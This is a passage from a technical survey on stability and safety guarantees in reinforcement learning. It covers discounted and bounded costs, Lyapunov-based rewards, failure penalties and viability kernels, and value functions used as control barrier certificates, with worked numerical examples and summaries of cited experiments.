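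When the cost is unbounded, a finite total discounted cost J limits how fast the state can grow, though it still does not prove stability. With cost x², each discounted term is at most J, so γᵗx_t² ≤ J(x₀), and for γ = 0.99 the state can grow by only about 0.5% per step in the long run. *Stochastic output feedback MPC with intermittent observations* (2020) warns of this kind of gradual divergence and adds a bound on the undiscounted cost to exclude it. A bounded cost removes the limit on growth, because J is then finite even if the state doubles at every step.

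Theorists have still found bounded costs convenient, because costs after d steps can add at most γᵈℓmax/(1 − γ) to the total. Optimistic planning, which searches a tree of action sequences and extends the most promising branch first, relies on costs between 0 and 1 for an error bound of this form. In *Optimistic planning for the near-optimal control of nonlinear switched discrete-time systems*, Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2019) call this requirement unnatural for control because it excludes quadratic costs. The error bound also stays the same size near the target, where J is close to 0. Their modified algorithm accepts unbounded costs, and its error bound shrinks as the state approaches the target.

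### How fast J can rise

Subtracting J(x) = ℓ + γJ(x+) from J(x+) gives

J(x+) − J(x) = (1 − γ)J(x+) − ℓ ≤ ℓmax − ℓ,

because (1 − γ)J(x+) is at most ℓmax. In the worst case, a step that costs nothing can raise J by ℓmax. This is a one-step rise bound without any decay, so it gives no ultimate bound.

As with any non-negative cost, J also grows by at most a factor of 1/γ per step, so after t steps

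J(x_t) ≤ J(x₀)/γᵗ.

This second bound is tighter until J comes within ℓmax of its ceiling. With γ = 0.99, J takes at least 230 steps to rise above ten times its starting value, or 4.6 seconds at 50 steps per second.

Both bounds hold for any policy, including those that let the system diverge, so they can guarantee safety only for a limited number of steps. If J is at least b at every unsafe state, the system stays safe while J(x₀)/γᵗ is below b. Suppose the heating fails and a room that starts on target drifts by 0.1 degrees a minute forever, with a cost of 1 for each minute it spends more than 2 degrees off target. The first cost comes after 21 minutes, so J(x₀) = 0.99²¹ × 100 ≈ 81, and J = 100 at every unsafe state. An increase of less than a quarter takes J to 100, and the bound rules that out before minute 21, which is exactly when the room leaves the safe range.

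Longer guarantees require J(x₀) to be very small. For a guarantee of 1,000 steps, it must be below 0.0043, because b cannot exceed 100 here. A learned value function is unlikely to be accurate enough to confirm that.

De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, get a finite-time guarantee from the size of the return rather than its change. They add to any bounded reward a bonus for each step in a goal region and a penalty for leaving it. If the reward outside the region never exceeds U, a system that never enters the region has a return of at most U/(1 − γ), so a higher return proves that the system entered it. With a suitable bonus and penalty, a return above a chosen threshold also proves that the system arrived by a deadline and stayed until a given later time. This test needs no model of the system, but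 it covers only the starting state whose return was computed. Discounting also limits the test, because the required penalty eventually grows by a factor of about 1/γ for each additional step in the region.

### When doing nothing becomes optimal

A bounded cost can also change which policy is optimal. For the system x+ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², the optimal policy stabilises every start when γ is above 1/3. Now cap the state's part of the cost at 1, so that

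ℓ = min(x², 1) + u², with γ = 0.9.

Doing nothing costs at most 1 per step, or 10 in total, so the optimal J is at most 10. The control effort needed to stabilise the system has no such limit. After t steps, the state is

x_t = 2ᵗ(x₀ + u₀/2 + u₁/4 + … + u_{t−1}/2ᵗ).

Since 2ᵗ grows without limit, x_t can stay bounded only if the bracket shrinks to 0, so the terms with u must add up to −x₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. We write each term u_k/2ᵏ⁺¹ as the product of √γᵏ·u_k and 1/(√γᵏ·2ᵏ⁺¹), and get

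x₀² ≤ (u₀² + γu₁² + γ²u₂² + …) × 1/(4 − 1/γ).

The first factor, the discounted control cost, must therefore be at least (4 − 1/γ)x₀², or about 2.89x₀². This exceeds 10 when |x₀| is above 1.86. From any such start, every plan that keeps the state bounded has a higher cost than applying no control, so the optimal policy lets the state diverge.

The exact switch comes slightly earlier. The following J solves the Bellman equation for this problem, and since that equation has only one bounded solution, it is the true value function:

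| Distance from 0 | J | Optimal action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 4.16x² | −1.58x | 0.42x |
| 1 to 1.69 | 1 + 3.16x² | −1.58x | 0.42x |
| above 1.69 | 10 | 0 | 2x |

At distances up to 1.69, the policy is the same as for the uncapped cost. J is still a Lyapunov function for these states, and its sublevel sets for levels below 10 are bounded and forward invariant. But the policy does nothing to bring the state back from farther away, for example if a gust pushes it from 1.6 to 1.7.

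*Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2017) distinguishes the lowest cost over all policies from the lowest cost over stable policies. In this example, the two are equal near the target and differ farther out. From x₀ = 3, the lowest cost over all policies is 10, while any stable policy costs at least 26.

A higher discount factor enlarges the region that the policy stabilises, but this region stays bounded for every γ below 1. By the same inequality, it cannot extend beyond 5.8 for γ = 0.99 or 18.3 for γ = 0.999. Raising the cap from 1 to M also scales the region by a factor of √M. With γ = 0.9, the policy then stabilises starting states up to 1.69√M, so covering those up to 10 requires a cap of about 35.

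The stability theorems from the previous section don't cover this example because it violates their detectability assumption, W(x+) − W(x) ≤ ℓ − w(x). Granzotto and colleagues require this inequality to hold for every action, with a w that grows without limit as the state moves away. If the controller does nothing, ℓ is at most 1 while the state doubles at every step. W would then have to fall by ever larger amounts forever, which is impossible because W is non-negative. With a bounded cost, the assumption can hold on an unbounded state space only if the system returns from far away whatever the controller does.

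### Only one side of the bound does harm

A reward with an upper limit but no lower limit does not cause this problem. Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, use the reward R − xᵀQx, which is at most R but falls without limit as x moves away from the target. The corresponding cost is xᵀQx, and J is R/(1 − γ) minus the discounted sum of rewards. They assume that J is at most a|x|² for every γ. If xᵀQx is also at least b|x|², the optimal policy stabilises the system when γ > a/(a + b), the threshold from the previous section.

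But a neural network can only approximate the optimal policy. If the network is accurate enough, the state is guaranteed only to reach a small neighbourhood of the target and stay there. To make the state converge to the target itself, the algorithm estimates a linear model of the system near the target and trains the network to match the best linear controller for that model.

### A bounded reward built from a Lyapunov function

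If a designer already has a suitable V, the reward can be bounded and still lead to a stable policy. One such V is a control Lyapunov function, which some action can lower by at least a fixed fraction at every state. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added such a function to an unbounded cost. In *CLF-RL*, Li, Olkin and colleagues (2025) turned one into a bounded reward for a walking humanoid robot. They plan a walking motion, then compute V from the robot's deviation from that plan.

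Their reward has one term that is highest when V is 0 and another that applies a penalty when V falls too slowly. The penalty differs between two states with the same deviation if one is returning to the plan and the other is moving away from it. In simulation, adding the penalty brought the robot's average speed closer to the commanded speed.

On the real robot, they compared the resulting policy with one trained on a conventional hand-tuned reward. With 3.55 kilograms in a backpack, the robot walked about as accurately under the new policy as it did without the load, but under the conventional policy it drifted off course and hit a table. The robot also completed a quarter-mile outdoor walk under the new policy without falling. *Chasing Stability* (Olkin, Li and colleagues, 2025) later used the same approach to make the robot run.

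Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, then asked whether the optimal policy for such a reward is stable. They analyse the reward

β exp(−V(x)/s) − κ clip([V(x+) − V(x) + λV(x)]/s′) − w|u|²,

where clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The first term falls from β towards 0 as V grows, and the scale s (σ² in the paper) sets how quickly. The second term is 0 if V falls by at least the fraction λ in one step, and otherwise costs up to κ. The third discourages large actions. The actions come from a bounded set, so the whole reward is bounded.

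The highest possible reward is β. Subtracting the reward from β gives a cost whose first part is

φ(V) = β(1 − exp(−V/s)).

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign in the exponent, which would make the cost negative, but its proof uses the correct sign. For small V, φ(V) is close to (β/s)V, so it behaves like an unbounded cost, but it flattens out as V grows. For V up to some level v̄, φ(V) lies between (β/s)exp(−v̄/s)V and (β/s)V.

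Their Theorem 3 makes three assumptions. V lies between two positive multiples of |x|². A known policy lowers V by at least the fraction λ at every step. Under that policy, the penalty w|u|² is at most rV for some constant r. Let

q = (1/γ)[1 − (1 − γ(1 − λ)) exp(−v̄/s)/(1 + rs/β)].

If q is below 1, then J(x+) ≤ qJ(x) wherever V ≤ v̄, and the state converges exponentially to the target from a smaller sublevel set of V.

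The proof goes as follows:

1. Following the known policy forever costs at most (β/s + r)V/(1 − γ(1 − λ)), since V shrinks by the factor 1 − λ or faster at each step. The optimal J cannot be higher.
2. The present cost is at least φ(V), which is at least (β/s)exp(−v̄/s)V.
3. Together, these bounds limit J to a fixed multiple C of the present cost. The identity for J then gives J(x+) ≤ qJ(x), as in Gaitsgory and colleagues' condition.
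4. This inequality holds only where V ≤ v̄, so the state must not leave that region. Since J is at least φ(V), a sublevel set of J at a low enough level lies inside it. That set is forward invariant and contains a smaller sublevel set of V, from which the guarantee starts.

### How large is the certified region?

The theorem guarantees that a suitable starting set exists but does not give its size. A size can be calculated from the theorem's inequalities, and the following figures are this report's own calculations for λ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and no penalty on actions (r = 0).

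The condition q < 1 becomes exp(−v̄/s) > (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)) = 0.01/0.109, so v̄ must be below s × ln 10.9, or about 2.39s. To keep V below v̄, J must start at or below φ(v̄), which is about 0.91β when v̄ = 2.39s. The upper bound on J in step 1 guarantees this only if V starts at or below 0.109 × 0.91s, or about 0.10s.

| Region analysed, v̄ | Decay factor q of J | Guaranteed starting set |
|---|---|---|
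| 0.5s | 0.943 | V ≤ 0.043s |
| s | 0.970 | V ≤ 0.069s |
| 2s | 0.995 | V ≤ 0.094s |
| 2.39s | almost 1 | V ≤ 0.099s |

In general, the largest starting set this argument can certify is V < γλs. Raising γ therefore hardly enlarges the set, so the designer has to increase s or find a V that can fall faster.

Li and colleagues set s to the highest value that V can take for the largest deviation they expect. V is quadratic, so a starting set of 0.10s covers deviations up to about 31% of that size in every direction. A larger s would extend the guarantee but flatten the reward near the target. For the same size of error in learning J, the values of V that remain possible grow in proportion to s.

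*A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) deals with a similar conflict by adding two exponentials of different widths. One mainly affects how quickly the drone responds, and the other how accurately it settles.

A penalty on actions shrinks the certified region. If r = β/s, which makes the allowance for this penalty as large as the state cost near the target, v̄ falls to 1.70s and the starting set shrinks to 0.045s. If r is 9.9β/s or more, the theorem gives no guarantee. Some limit is unavoidable when control effort keeps growing with distance from the target but the state cost levels off, as the example x+ = 2x + u showed.

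### Convergence without containment

Without a penalty on actions, the limit of 2.39s comes from the straight-line bounds on φ, and a direct argument avoids it. Suppose the known policy lowers V by at least the fraction λ at every state. Then the first cost in its weighted average (1 − γ)J is φ(V(x)) and all later costs are smaller, so the average is below φ(V(x)). The optimal policy's average is no higher, and its present cost is at least φ(V(x)). By the identity, J therefore falls at every state except the target, for any discount factor and any s.

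The state also converges to the target. Far from the target, the present cost is close to β or higher, while (1 − γ)J stays at or below its starting value, which is less than β. At moderate distances, the average of future costs is clearly below the present cost. Outside any given neighbourhood of the target, J therefore falls by at least some fixed amount at each step. This cannot continue forever, so the state spends only finitely many steps outside that neighbourhood.

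This guarantees convergence from every start, but it does not confine the state on the way. One step costs at most β + κ, however far away it takes the state, which is 12 with the weights that Li and colleagues used (β = 10 and κ = 2). Under the known policy, the total cost from V = s could be as high as 71 if V falls by only 10% per step. The optimal policy would therefore take a detour of two or three steps through very distant states if it led straight to the target. Only a starting value of J below β rules out arbitrarily long detours, and the bound in step 1 guarantees such a value only for V below about 0.11s. A robot near a wall would still need the small starting set.

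### From the optimal policy to a trained one

The theorem concerns the optimal policy, which training is not guaranteed to find. Olkin and colleagues add two corollaries about robustness. If a bounded disturbance shifts the state at each step, the system is input-to-state stable, so small disturbances lead to small deviations. The same holds for a learned policy whose action always stays within a fixed distance of the optimal action, because the difference between the two acts like a disturbance.

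Both corollaries rely on J decreasing, which the theorem proves only in a limited region. The disturbance must therefore also be too small to push the state out of that region, but the corollaries do not state this condition. They also do not provide a way to measure how far a trained policy is from the optimal one.

The researchers tested the theory on a double integrator, a mass that the controller pushes along a line. They trained a policy with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and simulated it from 2,000 starting states. Every run stayed within the theorem's bound on the distance from the target. This test is fairly easy to pass because, with λ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and V = |x|², the bound allows the distance to grow to at least three times its starting value before it has to shrink, and to almost ten times if v̄ is close to 2.39s.

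Olkin and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot to walk with these rewards. From a standstill, it converged to the planned gait. The theorem does not cover this result because it addresses convergence to a single state, not to a repeating motion, and does not model the sudden changes in speed when a foot hits the ground. They list both as future work. They also point out that PPO trains a policy that picks actions partly at random, while the robot uses the average action, and that the analysis ignores the limits on what a neural network can represent.

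## How large must the penalty for failure be?

When the cost is capped, the optimal policy can let a distant state diverge because bringing it back would give a higher total cost. Designers usually try to prevent this by subtracting a penalty p from the reward when the system fails, choosing p by trial and error. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that under certain conditions some finite penalty is always large enough, and gave a formula for one. Penalties are easier to discuss in terms of rewards than costs, so "return" below means a discounted sum of rewards, and higher is better.

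### The viability kernel

Failure can become unavoidable many steps before it happens. Suppose the action u in the earlier system x+ = 2x + u must lie between −1 and 1, and failure means |x| ≥ 10. From x = 1, the action −1 keeps the state at 1 forever. From x = 1.01, even the best action, −1, moves the state to 1.02, then 1.04 and 1.08, and the state passes 10 on the tenth step.

The viability kernel, the set of states from which failure is avoidable, is therefore |x| ≤ 1. States with |x| between 1 and 10 have not failed yet, but every policy eventually leads from them to failure. A trajectory that leaves the kernel can't return without failing first, because any state that could reach the kernel without failing would itself be in the kernel.

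Finding the kernel usually takes a good model and a lot of computation, while using a penalty only requires detecting failure. But the learner may collect rewards before it fails, and the penalty has to outweigh them.

### A finite penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues assume a bounded reward and a system without disturbances. They also assume that from every state outside the kernel, the system fails within T_f steps under any policy. Failure ends the run, so the learner receives the penalty once and nothing afterwards.

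Outside the kernel, the penalty arrives within T_f steps and lowers the return by at least γ^(T_f) × p. The rewards collected before failure are bounded, so a large enough p makes the return from every state outside the kernel as low as we like. Inside the kernel, a safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its return doesn't depend on p. If p is large enough that the best return from leaving the kernel is below the worst return from staying, no optimal policy leaves.

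By the same argument, larger penalties do no harm in theory, because they lower only the returns of policies that fail. The optimal policy still earns the highest return of any safe policy.

The threshold above which the proof works is

p* = [R_out × (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − G_min] / γ^(T_f).

- R_out is the highest reward available outside the kernel. The fraction after it adds up the discounted rewards until failure.
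- R_leave is the highest reward for any action that leaves the kernel or starts outside it, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the state inside. Their difference allows for a gain on the step that leaves, and dividing by γ accounts for that step coming one step earlier.
- G_min is the lowest return, over all states in the kernel, that the best safe policy earns.
- Dividing by γ^(T_f) makes up for the discounting of the penalty.

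In the example, suppose states and actions come in hundredths, so that the nearest doomed states are ±1.01 and T_f = 10. Suppose also that a badly chosen task reward pays 1 outside the kernel and 0 inside. Then R_out and R_leave are 1, while R_stay and G_min are 0:

| γ | Rewards before failure | Allowance for leaving | γ¹⁰ | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10.47 | 1.01 | 0.904 | 12.7 |
| 0.9 | 6.86 | 1.11 | 0.349 | 22.9 |
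| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00098 | 4,095 |

A short-sighted learner collects less before failure, but it barely notices a penalty ten steps away, and this second effect is much larger.

The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a smaller one may also work. Here the reward depends only on the state, so the step that leaves the kernel still earns 0, and a smaller penalty is enough, just above 11.6 for γ = 0.99 and just above 2,047 for γ = 0.5.

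The formula can also give too small a penalty. If every reward outside the kernel is negative, it counts those rewards for the full T_f steps, although a policy might avoid most of them by failing at once. With rewards of −1 inside the kernel and −2 outside, γ = 0.99 and T_f = 10, the formula gives 87. But if one action leads straight to failure, any penalty below 98 makes failing at once better than staying in the kernel. Setting R_out to 0 when all rewards outside the kernel are negative corrects the bound, giving 111 in this example.

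### What makes the threshold large

Massiani and colleagues show how the task reward affects the required penalty, using a simplified satellite that must stay between two heights. They use γ = 0.6 and compute the value function on a grid. If the reward is 1 at the target orbit and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty works, because reaching the target already requires staying viable. A reward of 1 for being near the target height at any speed also goes to satellites that are about to crash or escape, and it requires a penalty of 111. A third reward subtracts terms for high speed and fuel use, which lowers the reward in some viable states, and it requires a penalty of 136.

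They advise making rewards positive inside the kernel and negative outside it, as far as the designer knows where the kernel is. If one doomed state always leads to another, penalising the earlier one also helps, because the penalty then comes sooner.

Looking further ahead can sometimes raise the threshold. In another example, set in continuous time, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per second while falling off the near end. The fall takes one second and the drive along the shelf takes five. If rewards lose most of their weight within 0.2 seconds, the threshold is 59. It drops to 4.4 when that time is one second, but rises to 5.4 at ten seconds, because the losses during the drive then carry more weight.

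The bound on the time to failure is the most restrictive assumption. Without rounding, the system x+ = 2x + u has no such bound, since a state just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail if it is close enough to 1. With the badly chosen reward, leaving the kernel by a tiny amount then earns almost 99 for γ = 0.99 before failure, and discounting reduces the penalty to almost nothing. No finite penalty therefore makes staying in the kernel optimal. If the state is instead rounded to steps of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the resolution of ordinary floating-point numbers near 1, T_f is 56. The threshold is about 78 for γ = 0.99, but about 3 × 10¹⁷ for γ = 0.5.

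Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption conflicts with the smooth models engineers normally use, but argue that such models are unrealistic at the edge of the kernel. For example, a standard description of honeybee landing implies that touchdown takes forever, yet bees do land, because their outstretched legs reach the surface first. This defence is reasonable for a physical machine, but for a learner trained in a simulator, the relevant time to failure is the simulator's.

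### Clipped rewards

Some training methods clip every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, which can make the penalty too small to prevent failure. In the worked example with γ = 0.99, a policy that leaves the kernel collects ten rewards of 1 and then a clipped penalty of −1, for a return of about 8.6. Staying inside earns 0, so the optimal policy leaves the kernel and fails. Raising p has no effect because the penalty is still clipped to −1.

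We could shrink the task reward instead, since the threshold is proportional to it. With a penalty of 1, the reward outside the kernel would have to be below about 0.08 for γ = 0.99 and below 0.00024 for γ = 0.5. The second reward would be hard to distinguish from zero during learning.

Paying the penalty repeatedly works better. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), a failed system stays failed and receives −C at every later step, which adds up to −C/(1 − γ). Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max and failure follows an unsafe action within H steps. Comparing the best return after an unsafe action with the worst return from staying safe shows that

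C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

is enough. In the worked example, failure comes at most 11 steps after the unsafe action, so C only has to exceed 0.12 for γ = 0.99, which fits easily into the clipped range. For γ = 0.5 it still has to exceed 2,047. A range of −1 to 1 suffices here only if γ is above 0.94.

### When some risk is acceptable

A penalty can rule out failure, but it cannot reliably set a small, non-zero risk. Massiani and colleagues show this with two states, one viable and one failed. The example reduces to one choice, either staying safe for a reward of 0 or taking a reward of 1 and failing one step later. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure is capped at 0.01. A policy that takes the reward with probability θ has a discounted risk of 0.1θ, so the best permitted policy has θ = 0.1.

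With a penalty p, the expected return is θ(1 − 0.1p). The optimal policy always fails if p is below 10 and never fails if p is above 10. If p is exactly 10, every θ gives the same expected return, including the one at which failure is certain. No penalty therefore makes θ = 0.1 the only optimal choice. Constrained decision processes are better suited to such tasks because they limit the risk directly.

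Random systems raise a related problem, because often no policy can avoid failure with certainty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore ask for the lowest achievable probability of failure. They study tasks that eventually end, without discounting, and derive a sufficient penalty of

(R_max − R_min) × D/C,

where task rewards lie between R_min and R_max. D is the longest expected duration of the task under any policy that finishes it. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference in failure risk between two policies, each pair compared at the state where it differs most. As randomness drowns out the policy's influence, C approaches 0 and the penalty grows without limit.

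The minimum in this definition should cover only policies that differ in risk. Otherwise C is 0 whenever two policies are equally safe, as when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. The paper also states that every smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards. This is too strong, because a large reward for reaching the goal safely can make even a small penalty sufficient.

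In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid calculating D and C by setting the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values the learner has estimated so far. They also tested fixed penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid world with lava, where a random action replaces the chosen one a quarter of the time. Large penalties slowed learning, so a larger penalty can make the optimal policy harder to find even though it never makes that policy worse.

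### Penalties for policies that act at random

Many learning algorithms, including SAC, add a bonus for randomness to the reward, equal to a temperature α times the entropy of the policy. The optimal policy then gives every action, including unsafe ones, a positive probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty can make such a policy completely safe.

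A large enough penalty provably pushes the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen δ > 0. This may not be enough over a long run. If one action in every state is unsafe and has probability 0.001, the system has a 63% probability of leaving the kernel within 1,000 steps. But above some finite penalty, the policy that always takes the most likely action is safe, and engineers often deploy that policy after training.

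The penalty has to grow with the temperature, α. Lowering an action's value by α relative to another's makes it less likely by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a higher temperature requires a larger difference in value for the same reduction in likelihood. In a grid world with a cliff, Massiani and colleagues found that any fixed penalty eventually became too small as the temperature rose.

When the penalty is large enough, the entropy bonus also tends to keep the optimal policy away from the edge of the kernel, where fewer actions are safe and a safe policy can therefore collect less entropy. In one test, the researchers rewarded a pendulum for leaning at 40 degrees, an angle at which its motor was too weak to stop it from falling, and set a penalty of 90 for passing 90 degrees. Policies trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood more noise in their actions. A simulated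 one-legged hopper also became more robust at higher temperatures, but it hopped more slowly, and some policies just stood still. The theory covers the effect of the penalty, but the evidence for this added robustness is so far experimental.

### A value function that is a barrier function

When the penalty is large enough, the value function has a gap between viable and doomed states, so a threshold can recover the viability kernel. But the gap can be narrow. For the satellite with the simplest reward and a penalty of 1, only thresholds between −0.0054 and 0 work, so a learned value function would have to be very accurate to separate the two sets of states.

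Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Your Value Function is a Control Barrier Function*, widen the gap by rewarding only survival. Each safe step earns 1, and failure earns 0 and ends the run. From any state in the viability kernel, the optimal policy collects 1 forever, for a return of 1/(1 − γ). If every doomed state fails within H steps, it collects at most H rewards, so its return is at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ). The two differ by at least

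γᴴ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, viable states are worth 100 and doomed ones at most 9.6.

For any threshold R between these values, let h be the optimal value minus R. Then h is negative at every failed or doomed state. At every viable state, h equals 100 − R, and some action leads to another viable state, where h has the same value. So h satisfies the barrier condition h(x+) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) for every α, and it certifies the whole viability kernel.

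J assigns a cost of 1 to every step after failure. It is 0 throughout the kernel and at least 90.4 elsewhere. The upper bound on discounted values made distant states hard to tell apart, but it is not a problem here because h only has to separate two groups of states.

### How much error can the threshold absorb?

Suppose a learned value function is within ε of the optimal one at every state. Estimates for viable states are then at least 100 − ε, and those for doomed states are at most 9.6 + ε. A threshold can separate them as long as

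ε < γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)) ≈ 45.

Tan and colleagues state this condition in their theorem, but their worked example replaces γᴴ with 1 − γᴴ and reports an allowable error of about 47. The example's formula gives 4.8, not 47. An error of 47 is too large, because a doomed state could then score 56.6 and a viable one only 53.

In practice, the tolerable error is smaller than 45 on a scale of 100. The experiments use R = 50, for which the limit is about 40. They also use α = 0.1, which allows h to fall by only 10% in one step. If errors make h too high at one viable state and too low at the next, this condition can fail once ε exceeds about 2.6. Safety needs only α = 1, so a function can fail this stricter condition and still separate safe states from those from which failure is inevitable.

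The time to failure matters too. An optimal value of 50 corresponds to surviving for about 70 steps, so with R = 50, even a perfect value function would classify a doomed state as safe if failure were further away than that. Tan and colleagues do not measure H for their own system. For the worked example, they take H = 10 from the 2022 paper on imagining the near future.

Finally, the limit on ε applies at every state, including those that the learner never visited. A small average error does not establish it.

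### The CartPole experiment

CartPole is a standard test in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. Tan and colleagues count a run as failed when the cart is 2.4 units from the centre or the pole tilts by 12 degrees. They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the return of each action, for two million steps, and tested two changes to the plain network. The first bounds the output between 0 and 100. The second adds a training loss that pulls the value towards 0 at sampled failure states. The learner never reaches most of these states because each run ends at the first failure.

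They then scored each function on sampled states. Validity is the share of states at which it satisfies the barrier conditions. Coverage is the share that it marks as safe. The table gives averages over five training runs, where the highest possible return is 500:

| Network | Return | Training error | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 493 | 2.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Bounded output | 500 | 2.09 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
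| Loss at failure states | 465 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With both changes, validity reached about 100%. The researchers also trained all these networks from a wide range of starting states. When they removed this variety when training the network with both changes, coverage fell.

Neither return nor training error revealed the bad certificates. The plain network balanced the pole almost perfectly, yet its function violated the barrier conditions at more than half of the sampled states. The network with the lowest return and the lowest training error in the table had only the second-highest validity. A good policy visits few states near failure, so its return depends little on the values there. Training error measures the mismatch between successive estimates, which can accumulate. When γ = 0.99, an error of 0.45 at every step can put the value off by 45.

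Validity and coverage have to be read together. A function that marks no state as safe is valid everywhere but useless. High coverage may mean only that the function marks states as safe when failure from them is unavoidable, as the plain network's scores suggest.

Tan and colleagues also used the functions as safety filters. A controller chose actions at random, and the filter replaced any action whose estimated return was below R with the action with the highest estimate. Runs lasted about 9 steps on average with the plain network and about 21 with either change alone. Functions with higher validity made better filters, but even the best did not prevent every failure in 100 runs. The researchers therefore describe validity as statistical evidence of safety rather than proof.

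A repeat of the filter test on three simulated walking robots used stored data instead of new trials. Without a filter, random actions usually ended a run within 30 steps. On two of the three robots, runs lasted longest with filters trained on data from random actions rather than from an expert. This makes sense because a filter for random actions has to recognise the states those actions lead to, which an expert rarely visits.

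### Later value-based certificates

*V-OCBF* (Tayal et al., 2026) also learns a barrier function from stored data. Its training objective never evaluates the function on actions outside the data, where estimates would be least reliable, and the resulting filter led to substantially fewer safety violations than the methods it was compared with. Kushwaha and Biron note that generalising beyond the data remains a central difficulty for learned certificates. Wei, Li and Liu make a similar point about neural value functions for reachability, and build verification into training because earlier work could not verify the functions' safe regions.

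*Certificated Actor-Critic* (2025) starts from a known barrier function and bases the reward on whether each action satisfies the barrier condition. A value of exactly 0 at a state certifies that the policy is safe when started there. Learned estimates are rarely exactly 0, so in practice the test needs a tolerance. How large the tolerance can be without certifying an unsafe policy again depends on how late a violation can occur.

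For random systems, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, consider requirements of the form "if the system visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often". For example, a delivery robot that keeps working must keep returning to its charger. The reward is 1 in B, and also in states from which the policy will never visit A or B again. If the policy meets the requirement with probability one, then 1/(1 − γ) minus its value function does not rise on average outside B. At states in A but not in B, it falls by at least

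(1 − γ)γ^(H̄ − 1)

on average, where H̄ bounds the expected time from those states to the next rewarded one. A function with these properties proves that the policy meets the requirement, so one can train a policy, compute its value function and check the result.

With γ = 0.99, the guaranteed fall is 0.009 for H̄ = 10 but only about 4 × 10⁻⁷ for H̄ = 1,000, so a learned value function would have to be extremely accurate to pass the check on slow tasks. Abate and colleagues confirmed their theorems on a small grid world, where they could solve the Bellman equations directly for the values. This reward requires knowing which states the policy never leaves for A or B, so they give a second design that needs only the requirement.

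## How do learning algorithms build the Lyapunov condition into training?

Most of the certificates so far are established after training, by checking whether a function of the state decreases under the trained policy. That is too late for a learner that practises on a real machine, because it has to try actions before it knows whether they are bad. Researchers have therefore built the Lyapunov condition into training. Some methods restrict the learner's actions, some restrict the states it may visit, some limit its expected cost, and some add the condition to the training loss of its networks. Methods that assume less about the system tend to give weaker guarantees.

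### Giving the learner only safe choices

Perkins and Barto let the learner choose only actions that lower a Lyapunov function V, so their guarantee already holds during training. The designer has to know a suitable V and enough about the system to tell which actions lower it.

They tested this on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly. In their units, the pendulum has energy 2 when it stands upright at rest. With the motor off, it swings up by itself from any other state with energy 2. They set V to 2 minus the energy. Once a second, the learner picks one of two controllers, which push in the direction of motion at full or half strength, with a small correction where the push would balance gravity. Both raise the energy by at least a fixed amount per second, so V reaches 0 within a bounded time whichever controllers the learner picks. The motor then switches off, so the energy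 never exceeds 2.

Perkins and Barto compared this learner with three that had more freedom. Each test trial had a limit of 900 seconds:

| Learner's options | First 10 tests that succeed | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 25.3 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| The same, plus constant torque either way | 96% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
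| Constant torque either way | 82% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant torque, plus a balancing controller and no automatic switch-off | 50% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

The restricted learner was reliable from the start, but by the end it took about 12% longer than the least restricted one. The motor adds energy slowly while the pendulum is nearly still, so braking hard before each turn saves time by getting the pendulum moving again sooner. However, braking briefly lowers the energy, which violates the Lyapunov condition.

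The learner in the second row is guaranteed to reach the target with probability one during training, but not afterwards. The guarantee holds because the learner picks a random action a tenth of the time during training, which gives it at least a 5% chance per step of choosing an energy-raising controller. No training trial took longer than 81 seconds. Exploration was off in the tests, so the learner could repeat the same useless torque until time ran out.

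Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, apply the same idea to a simulated quadcopter that must settle into a hover. Each action selects a set of gains, the numbers that determine how strongly the controller reacts to errors in quantities such as position and speed. They prove that the error stays bounded under any single set of gains, and conclude that a safe set is forward invariant however the learner switches between them.

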